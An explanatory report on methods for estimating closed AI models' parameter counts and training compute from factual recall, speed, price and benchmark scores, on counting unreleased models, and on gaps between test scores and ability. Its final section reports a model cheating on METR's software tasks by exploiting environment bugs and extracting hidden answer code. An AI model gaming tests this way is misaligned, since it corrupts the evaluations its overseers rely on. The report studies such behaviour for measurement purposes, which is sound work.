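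The error rate probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Li had results for 100 open models with published sizes, but he excluded those that refused too many questions or that later training had degraded. An observer can spot a badly wrong estimate for an open model by comparing it with the true size, but can't do this for a closed one. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Li's line gives 2.2 trillion when the model reasons before answering but 181 billion when it doesn't. The smaller V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its estimate is 1.5 trillion, 5.4 times too high.

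Refusals are a particular problem because Li's test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions at the fifth level of obscurity, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Their overall scores, 72.6% and 51.1%, correspond to estimates of 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to have made the newer model 22 times smaller, so Li treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

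He could instead deduct points for wrong answers, which favours models that admit ignorance. The open models provide little help in choosing the deduction:

| Deduction for a wrong answer | R² on open models | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 5.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.5 points | 0.935 | 5.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
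| 1 point | 0.934 | 5.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 points | 0.920 | 5.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The fit is good in every row, but GPT-4.1 appears four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 in the first row and slightly smaller in the last. Li recommends the method for rough sizes and relative rankings, but the ranking of these two models depends on the scoring rule.

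An earlier dispute had exposed this weakness. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the code and found that it didn't match the paper. Models lost a point for each wrong answer, so small models that guessed a lot should have had negative scores on the hardest levels, but the code raised those scores to zero. This flattened the line, so a high score translated into a larger size. After removing this floor and 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion.

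They didn't claim that 1.5 trillion parameters was right. Removing the floor had lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815, so an observer who picked the version with the better fit would have chosen the much larger estimate. Li replied that he had picked his settings that way. He listed ten combinations of settings that produced estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

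A more cautious approach is to estimate only a model's minimum size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures how much popular text a model has memorised and uses this to calculate a lower bound on its size. He reports that the bounds were reliable on a broad set of open models. His bounds for closed models differ sharply between developers. They grow a lot from one generation to the next at some developers, but stay under a fairly strict ceiling at others.

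### Size from price and speed

An observer can also estimate a model's size from how fast it writes. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chips have to read from memory every parameter that the model uses for that token. This limits the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (parameters used × bytes per parameter)

Eight H100 chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second from memory. If a model running on these chips writes 100 tokens a second for one user, it can use at most about 270 billion parameters per token at one byte each, or 540 billion at half a byte. On newer chips with twice the bandwidth, both limits double. Some services have a small model draft several tokens and the large model check them all at once, which can make the speed higher than this calculation allows.

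The observer usually knows neither the chips nor the number of bytes. Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more, but he cites no error rate from a sample of open models.

Prices are harder to interpret, because they also include the seller's profit margin. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note that DeepSeek charges much less for its V4 model than American services charge for comparable ones. They can't tell whether the reason is cheaper Chinese chips, DeepSeek's control of more of the supply chain or subsidised capacity. An observer who assumed that DeepSeek had American costs would probably underestimate V4's size.

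Speed and factual recall reflect different parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. Speed depends mainly on the active parameters, while recall depends more on the total. Total parameters explain 67% of the variation in Li's scores for such models, compared with 41% for active parameters. A speed-based estimate far below a recall-based one may therefore mean that the model uses a small share of its parameters for each token, and averaging the two estimates would give a number with no clear meaning.

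### Training compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses enough, Epoch AI calculates training compute directly, either from the chips and training time or from the model's design and the amount of training data. For many closed models it has none of these details, so it estimates their training compute from benchmark scores, using a method described in its *Estimation*. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Finally, it combines the results from different benchmarks with anything known about the developer's hardware.

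Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, once models have more than 10^24 FLOP. Suppose an open model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60% and a closed model scores 66%. The closed model's estimated compute is

10^25 × 10^(6 ÷ 12) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If three of those six points came from luck or practice on similar questions, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.8. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the slope is steeper (17 points), but the scores are much noisier.

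Newer models also do better with the same compute. Li found a rise of 2 GPQA points a month, which would add 12 points in half a year, as much as a tenfold increase in compute. His comparison holds model size constant but not compute, so some of that rise may come from training on more data. Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting the curves to similar models. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But this requires judging how efficiently a closed model was trained, which is also hidden.

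Epoch AI tests the procedure by withholding some benchmark scores and checking that the estimates remain reasonable. This can show that an estimate doesn't depend on one unusual benchmark, but the compute estimate could still be wrong, because a closed model with better training data could score higher than expected for its compute on every benchmark at once. The documentation doesn't report a sample size or an error rate for this test.

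Epoch AI labels each of its estimates by confidence. The 90% range is a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The estimate for the original GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports about its training, is labeled speculative.

Epoch AI also warns against using compute estimates derived from benchmark scores to study how compute affects those scores, since the result would be circular. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem because it is built without assuming any relation between compute and performance.

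### Why closed models may not follow the same line

The largest closed models may be too big for the comparison. Only two of the models Li used to fit his line have a trillion parameters or more, and his 11 highest estimates for closed models all exceed the size of the largest open model in his sample.

Closed models may also differ from open ones in design. Among open models, mixture-of-experts models score 2 to 4 points higher in Li's test than dense models with the same number of parameters, which use all of them for every token. Li fitted one line to both kinds. Fitting only the mixture-of-experts models would raise his estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters.

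Some open developers distill closed models, training their own models on the closed models' output. The open model then benefits from compute that another company used, so it scores higher than its own recorded compute would suggest. If many of the open models in the fit are like this, the curve assigns too little compute to each score, and the observer will underestimate the compute used for closed models trained without distillation. Li found possible traces of distillation in shared mistakes. When models from different developers both get an obscure question wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o, and several other models, 36 to 50% of the time.

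Post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason or refuse requests, can change a score without changing the number of parameters. A model that another company derived from DeepSeek V3.1 still has 671 billion parameters, but Li's line gives an estimate of 8 billion. On reasoning tests, extra practice can instead raise the score and make the original training run look larger than it was.

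Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. An observer who calibrates on open models' scores will underestimate the compute of closed models if open developers do more of this tuning, and overestimate it if closed developers do more.

These differences push in both directions, so an observer can't correct for them with a single factor but can widen the range. If the observer thinks the open-closed difference could easily be 0.2 either way and treats it as a second, independent error with that standard deviation, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36. The 90% range then grows from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 3.9.

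### Open models are about four months behind

In a May 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. An observer who wants to estimate the training compute of the best closed model therefore has to extrapolate from open models or wait for them to catch up.

An open model that reaches the same score as a closed one four months later may have used newer methods or distillation, so its compute may not match the closed model's. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.6-fold a year, or about 1.7-fold in four months. The compute gap would be about 1.7-fold if open developers followed the same compute trend four months later, but it could be much larger if they reached the score more efficiently.

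The four-month estimate may also understate the lag. If open models owe more of their scores to benchmark-specific training than closed models do, they are further behind in ability than the scores suggest.

### What a published model still conceals

An open model's files reveal its size and design but not how much training it received. For models that process text, Epoch AI uses the approximation

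training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 20 billion active parameters needs 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 40 trillion. The finished model is the same size on disk either way, so outsiders have to guess the training compute unless the developer discloses the token count or hardware details.

Many developers disclose neither. Epoch AI reports that its database of notable models had 70 new base models for 2023, only 44 of which had a value for training compute.

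Ríos and colleagues searched model descriptions, research papers and code for signs of the hardware used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any chip for at least 40%. Epoch AI lists the training hardware for 38% of the closed models in its notable-models database, but the two samples are too different to show which kind of developer is more open. The most-downloaded models also include many small ones, so the 40% may not apply to the few large models that matter most for estimates of the frontier.

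Even a positive sign provides little information. A mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, counted as strong evidence, but it doesn't show how many chips were used or how long training took, and it may only be part of the instructions for running the model.

Errors in the open models' recorded training compute can distort the fit. Suppose their true compute has a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 log scale, and the recorded values contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, which corresponds to Epoch AI's "confident" label. The fitted line will be about 8% too flat. For a closed model with 100 times the average compute, the estimate will then be about 1.5 times the true value.

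The test scores can also be wrong, because observers often use open models through other companies' services instead of running the files themselves. Ríos and colleagues cite a case in which the open model GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from roughly 0 to 85% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the service. Li, who used many of his models through such services, cites research in which 11 of 31 services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights.

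### Harder tests

Leaving out one model at a time is a weak test, because closely related models remain in the data used for the fit. Leaving out all of a developer's models is closer to the real task, since an observer estimating the size of a Claude model has no open Claude model to calibrate on. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Llama models recalled more facts than their size predicted, and Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models recalled fewer.

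Li's results contain similar differences. His table has ten entries for GLM models of known size from the Chinese developer Z.ai, some for the same model with and without reasoning. All ten estimates are too high, by an average factor of 1.8. His ten estimates for Gemma models are too low by an average of about 16%. The estimate for a closed model could therefore change by a factor of two depending on which of these developers its maker resembles, and a reader couldn't tell which from the score.

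Another hard test is to fit the line to smaller models and predict the largest. Li didn't run this test, but his published figures allow a rough version, because he also fitted a line to his 52 dense models, most of which are small. For his entries for open mixture-of-experts models above 600 billion parameters, excluding two that post-training had badly degraded, that line's estimates are too high by an average factor of 1.6. Li's main line, which includes large mixture-of-experts models in the fit, is off by an average factor of only about 1.1. A change of scale and design can therefore produce an error as large as the one in the hypothetical example, and leaving out one model at a time would barely reveal it. The size of the error is uncertain because the 13 entries come from only three developers.

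The best test comes when a developer publishes a model that used to be closed. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, did this in August 2025 with Grok-2, about a year after its launch. Anyone who had already estimated Grok-2's size could compare the estimate with the real number. Only estimates made before the release count, because a researcher who knows the answer can adjust the estimation method's settings until they produce it. The release couldn't be used to check estimates of training compute, because the files don't contain that figure.

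Leaked parameter counts are a poor substitute for the known sizes of open-weight models. Li's table lists the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a leaked figure that OpenAI has never confirmed, but GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion on Li's line. Either the method or the leak could be wrong, or GPT-4 might have learned fewer facts for its size than newer models do.

One release isn't enough to establish whether closed models differ systematically. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.2 is well within normal error. Averaging over nine releases would reduce the standard error to 0.1, and a difference of 0.2 would begin to be distinguishable from error. Nine models from one developer would provide less evidence, because that developer's habits would affect all of them. And if developers wait as long as xAI did with Grok-2, even nine releases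 would test the method only on closed models that are a year out of date.

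## Models that exist but have not been released

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model such as Grok-2 once its developer lets them send it questions. Before then, they may not know that the model exists. To account for unreleased models, an observer can count the models on public record and use past cases to estimate how long companies keep new models to themselves.

Researchers use the word "internal" for two different groups of models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls a model internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged work, even if customers can use it too. A model is unreleased if only its developer has access to it. Outside observers have trouble counting the unreleased models, whereas a model on sale is already on public record, even if the company's staff also rely heavily on it.

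### Counting the known models

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, meaning those that were state of the art, expensive to train, highly cited, widely used or historically important. In May 2025, it used this list to project how many notable models would exceed various levels of training compute. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

To make the projection, Epoch AI first estimates the compute of each future year's largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010. Finally, it draws as many models from that distribution as it expects developers to publish and counts those above the threshold. The three scenarios differ in how much companies invest,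 how many models they publish and how many of those come close to the largest run in compute.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These are counts of training runs, not products. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A company could therefore produce a much more capable model through further training without adding to the count.

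The list also becomes less complete further from the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those, about a quarter of the total, had a compute estimate. Epoch AI therefore warns that the total number of models well below the frontier could easily be four times its projection. By 2030 a model of 10^26 FLOP should be about as far behind the largest run as a model of 10^23 FLOP was in 2025, so the 235 models in the median scenario could be a small part of the total.

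Epoch AI expects its dataset to have much better coverage near the frontier, because the largest models usually become publicly known. But the dataset includes a model only after its developer publishes or releases it. Another forecast of the number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP through 2028 uses the same dataset, so agreement between the two forecasts would provide no evidence about unreleased models.

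### Cases with dates

To measure a release lag, an observer needs one date when the model existed inside the company and another when outsiders could use it. The second is usually easy to find. The first is harder, because the public generally learns about a system's capabilities when the developer releases it or shortly afterwards, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out. A few cases have usable dates for both, or at least a minimum lag:

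| Model | Known to exist inside the company | First access beyond invited testers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023, public | About 6 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025, paying users | At least 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | At least 27 days |
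| OpenAI's model for the Navier–Stokes proof | By 8 September 2026 | None at that date | Unknown |

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The lag was seven months if measured from the end of the model's initial training in August 2022. OpenAI announced o3 with test results, but the version it released four months later was not the one that produced those results. Whether the earlier version was ever released depends on how much a model can change and still count as the same one.

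According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and decided against general release. METR and Epoch AI had already tested the model by then. In June Anthropic (2026) described a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. For people outside the partner programme, the lag was much longer than 42 days, and they may never get access to Mythos Preview.

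For GPT-6 Astra, the 27 days are a minimum. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that by 7 August the company had been evaluating Astra's hacking abilities for at least several days. Training was under way earlier, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions that the company paused some of it for two weeks after a security incident involving other models. OpenAI then restricted Astra's internal use before letting staff use it more widely as a coding agent, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI made Astra available to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, so most users had access to only some of what Astra could do.

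Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution, produced by an internal system, to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The company described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and said that the effort had begun on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the effort used this model from the start, OpenAI already had it two days before Astra came out, and Astra was behind the frontier on the day of its release.

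A published result can show that an unreleased model exists, but it is a poor measure of how capable the model is. OpenAI released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so outsiders can verify the mathematics, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the comparison with Astra. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem, so some of the apparent lead may be due to the amount of computing used. There were also questions about the role of unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

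An earlier unreleased OpenAI model became known in a similar way, through its results on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems that eleven mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve. OpenAI's chief scientist first credited the model with six solutions and later with at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. Because companies choose which successes to announce, such results are better evidence that a model exists than of how often it succeeds.

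### Why recent lags look short

The lags in the table appear to shrink from six months for GPT-4 to four weeks for Astra, partly because they have different starting points. Astra's 27 days begin with a public warning, while GPT-4's six months begin with internal availability. But the lags would also appear to shrink if companies had changed nothing, because a model finished three months ago can be in the data only if its lag was under three months. Statisticians call this right truncation. GPT-4, which dates from 2022, could have stayed private for three years and still be in the table.

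Truncation differs from censoring, in which the observer knows that an item exists but not how long its wait will be. The Navier–Stokes model was censored on 8 September 2026, when outsiders knew about it but couldn't use it. If OpenAI had kept the proof to itself, the model would have been truncated and therefore missing from the table.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases, because cases can take weeks to reach the official record. They use older cases, whose reports have had time to arrive, to estimate how many recent ones are still missing. The method also works for models. Suppose companies finish 20 models every quarter. They release 8 of them in the same quarter, 6 a quarter later, 4 after two quarters and 2 after three. At the end of the year, an outsider has this record:

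| Finished in | Released in the same quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later | Known at year-end | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Quarter 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | not yet | 18 | 20 |
| Quarter 3 | 8 | 6 | not yet | not yet | 14 | 20 |
| Quarter 4 | 8 | not yet | not yet | not yet | 8 | 20 |

The average lag among the 60 known models is two months, but the true average is three months. If the number of finished models doubled every quarter, the observed average would fall to 1.2 months, because more of the known models would be recent ones with short lags.

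To correct for this, the observer works backwards from the longest lag, each time using only the quarters that have had enough time:

- Of the 20 models from quarter 1, 18 came out within two quarters, or 90%.
- Of the 36 models from quarters 1 and 2 that came out within two quarters, 28 came out within one, or 78%.
- Of the 42 models from quarters 1 to 3 that came out within one quarter, 24 came out in the quarter they were finished, or 57%.

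Multiplying these shares gives the part of a quarter's models that is normally out by each stage. It is 90% after two quarters, 90% × 78% = 70% after one, and 70% × 57% = 40% at the end of the same quarter. Then

estimated total = number released so far ÷ share normally released by now

For quarter 4 this gives 8 ÷ 0.40 = 20, and for quarter 3 it gives 14 ÷ 0.70 = 20. The observer has worked out that 20 models are missing without knowing anything about them individually.

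The estimate depends on companies releasing models at the same pace as before. If they became more cautious in quarter 4 and released 4 of the 20 models right away instead of 8, the estimate would be 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10, and a slowdown in releases would look like a slowdown in development. This could easily happen, since OpenAI has already delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened the model's safeguards. A pause in training, by contrast, delays the model's existence as well as its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in training models intended for release and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. An outsider who saw only a gap between releases couldn't tell whether training had been paused or only the release had been delayed.

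The method also misses models that companies never release. If companies finished five more models a quarter and never released them, the outsider's record would not change, and the estimate would still be 20.

Unreleased models could become more common. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant described a company that trains a large model, never releases it and uses it to train cheaper models for customers. Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and a habit of boasting. These are predictions from a small group, but using an unreleased model to train cheaper ones gives companies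 a commercial reason to keep their best model permanently out of outside observers' data.

The small number of models is another obstacle. In Epoch AI's historical data, a median of only three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A recent quarter may therefore have no releases, and the formula then gives an estimate of zero. The correction also needs every released model's completion date, which developers often don't publish.

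Epoch AI's list already has a problem similar to truncation. The number of notable models per year with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI believes this is mostly a gap in the data, partly because small models may need time to gain the citations or users that make them notable. In its aggressive scenario, Epoch AI treats the whole fall as a reporting delay and uses the faster growth of 2010 to 2021 instead.

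### How many models are waiting

Another estimate needs only the growth in the number of releases and a guess at the lag. If every model comes out after the same lag, the models that exist today are the ones that will be out one lag from now. So

coverage by number = models released by now ÷ models released by one lag from now

In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 30 at the start of 2027 to 80 at the start of 2028. Assuming steady percentage growth between those dates, the position at the start of 2027 would be:

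| Assumed lag | Models released | Finished but unreleased | Coverage by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| 3 months | 30 | 8 | 78% |
| 6 months | 30 | 19 | 61% |

These figures are too high if companies shelve some models. Any error in the projected growth also affects them, but the much larger uncertainty about the number of models may not. Coverage would be identical if the conservative scenario's count of 10 models grew at the same rate as the median scenario's count of 30.

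Under the two longer lags, 8 to 19 models are still unreleased. They are a modest share of the total, but they are the newest, so an observer who knows of 78% of all models may not know of any of the best ones.

### From months to capability

The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a six-month lag equals about 7 points. On the index's curve for ARC-AGI, 7 points would raise a model's expected score from 48% to about 80%. Mythos Preview's 42-day lag equals less than 2 points. Someone who can use only open-weight models is roughly another four months behind.

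The conversion assumes that progress is smooth, but capability rises in jumps because companies finish one model at a time. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and releases each after six months. The gap between its best internal model and its best released one then alternates between 10 points and 5 points every two months. The conversion gives the correct average, 7.5 points, but the actual gap is always 2.5 points larger or smaller.

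A jump can also be unusually large. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, so estimating the gap at less than 2 points would probably be much too low for the weeks when only the company's staff and testers could use Mythos Preview.

Anthropic tried to measure this change in pace with its own version of the ECI, built from benchmarks that it doesn't publish. It fitted one straight line to its earlier leading models and another to its later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models it used as the dividing point. If the ECI's yearly gain of 14 points increased by the same factors, the index would rise by between 13 and 30 points in six months.

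This range is an illustration, not a forecast. The two indices aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic's lines run through only a few models. Most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely, and a different selection of benchmarks could have changed the result. Anthropic doesn't know whether the steeper slope will continue. Still, the lowest ratio nearly doubles the gap, so uncertainty about the rate can matter as much as uncertainty about the lag.

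The rate and the lag may also change together. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* makes this point about how much more insiders know than outsiders. If AI begins to speed up AI research, two months of private knowledge could be worth far more than it is today, and the lag could grow or shrink. One reason it might grow, according to interviewees, is that a company can gain an advantage by using its best model for its own research before selling it.

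### What disclosure rules would reveal

An official register of models, including unreleased ones, would replace much of this guesswork. Existing laws provide parts of one.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. Since developers plan large training runs well in advance, a notification could arrive long before release. But the act largely exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and it is debatable whether that exemption covers a model that only its developer uses. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that some models may never leave the company that built them. If such models are exempt, the list will omit the models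 that outsiders have the most trouble finding.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's projection uses the same threshold, but the law also counts the compute used for later training. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. The largest developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models. State officials could therefore learn about a model before its release, but outside researchers would not, because the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

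California and New York both require large developers to report serious safety incidents, New York through its RAISE Act. These reports could reveal an unreleased model, but only after something has gone wrong, so they would not show how many other unreleased models had caused no incidents.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds three structural gaps in how AI regulation covers internal deployment. One is that the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, which could allow a company to use a system in its daily operations without any regulatory duties applying. AI companies could plausibly describe much of their internal use as research.

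Evaluators inside a company can see what the law doesn't require it to report. METR had access to the most capable internal models of four developers for its risk report on February and March 2026, the period when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. But if evaluators see a model only just before release, most of the lag has already passed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that thieves or employees could misuse a powerful model during that time. Evaluators also depend on the company to show them everything, and they publish their findings later, sometimes with redactions.

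Even an old count of existing models would help. Suppose a regulator announced in 2028 that 45 notable models above 10^26 FLOP had existed at the start of 2027, when outsiders knew of 30. Coverage on that date would have been 67%. With Epoch AI's median growth rate, a count of 45 implies an average lag of about five months if companies eventually released every model, or a shorter one if they shelved some. A list of which of the 45 were still unreleased a year later would help distinguish delayed models from shelved ones.

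## How far a test result falls short of what a model can do

Even a complete register of models would not show how capable each one is. Solving a test problem shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may be due to poor software, a small budget or a refusal. Testers therefore usually treat a score as a lower bound on ability.

This assumes that every pass is genuine. A model can also pass because the answers leaked into its training data, because it cheated, or because a faulty task accepts wrong answers. Let a be the share of tasks that the model could solve honestly under ideal conditions, e the share of those that it solves in the test, and f the share of the other tasks that it passes anyway. Then

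score = a × e + (1 − a) × f

Suppose the model's true ability, a, is 60% and e is 80%. If f is 10%, the score is 48% + 4% = 52%, which is below a. If f is 40%, the score is 48% + 16% = 64%, which is above a.

Some tests keep f close to zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026, so a model trained on earlier data can't have memorised the answers. The model has to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, which is verified by a checker built to withstand cheating. But by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so later models may have seen those solutions in training. Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems when it compares such models.

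Faulty tasks can also lower a score. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an estimated 10 to 40% of the problems in another Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, have no solution of the required form. A perfect mathematician could therefore score as little as 60%.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games, and the company looked for a reason in the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts.

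The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising long conversations instead of cutting them, raised the score to 38.3% while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra.

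ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so the lower score wasn't due to less spending.

The higher score is the better evidence of what Astra can do. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, as long as nobody compares scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the same games, although Sol had used the standard harness. When both use the standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

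An observer can't correct for the harness by applying the effect measured on another model. The new settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% would have predicted 88%, well short of the actual 99.9%.

### Budget and the form of the answer

In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI ran five models. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four solved none.

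Because of a billing mistake, this run can be scored at two budgets. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 before they stopped. Astra also solved a third problem at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score. The run therefore gives 2 solutions at $300 and 3 at about $550. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tool that reported the remaining budget was also wrong, and Astra might have paced its work differently with the right figure.

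Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems (7%), two and a half times as many as in the benchmark run. The total cost was more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run.

Luck accounts for some of the difference. Astra solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts. A model that succeeds a third of the time will fail three attempts in a row 30% of the time. Since the other four models got no extra attempts, their zeros are comparable with Astra's 2 but not its 5.

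A test can also understate a model's ability by requiring answers in a particular form. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, its written proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra work went into proving a known result that the Lean library didn't yet contain. A model could find a correct argument for an Erdős problem but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Requiring Lean nearly eliminates false passes, but it probably also widens the gap between the test result and what the model can do.

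By the end of October, 17 problems had been solved, a quarter of the list. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The total of 17 doesn't measure how far Astra's test result falls short of what the model can do, since it includes solutions from every solver, model and budget.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends heavily on what it does with these attempts:

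| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

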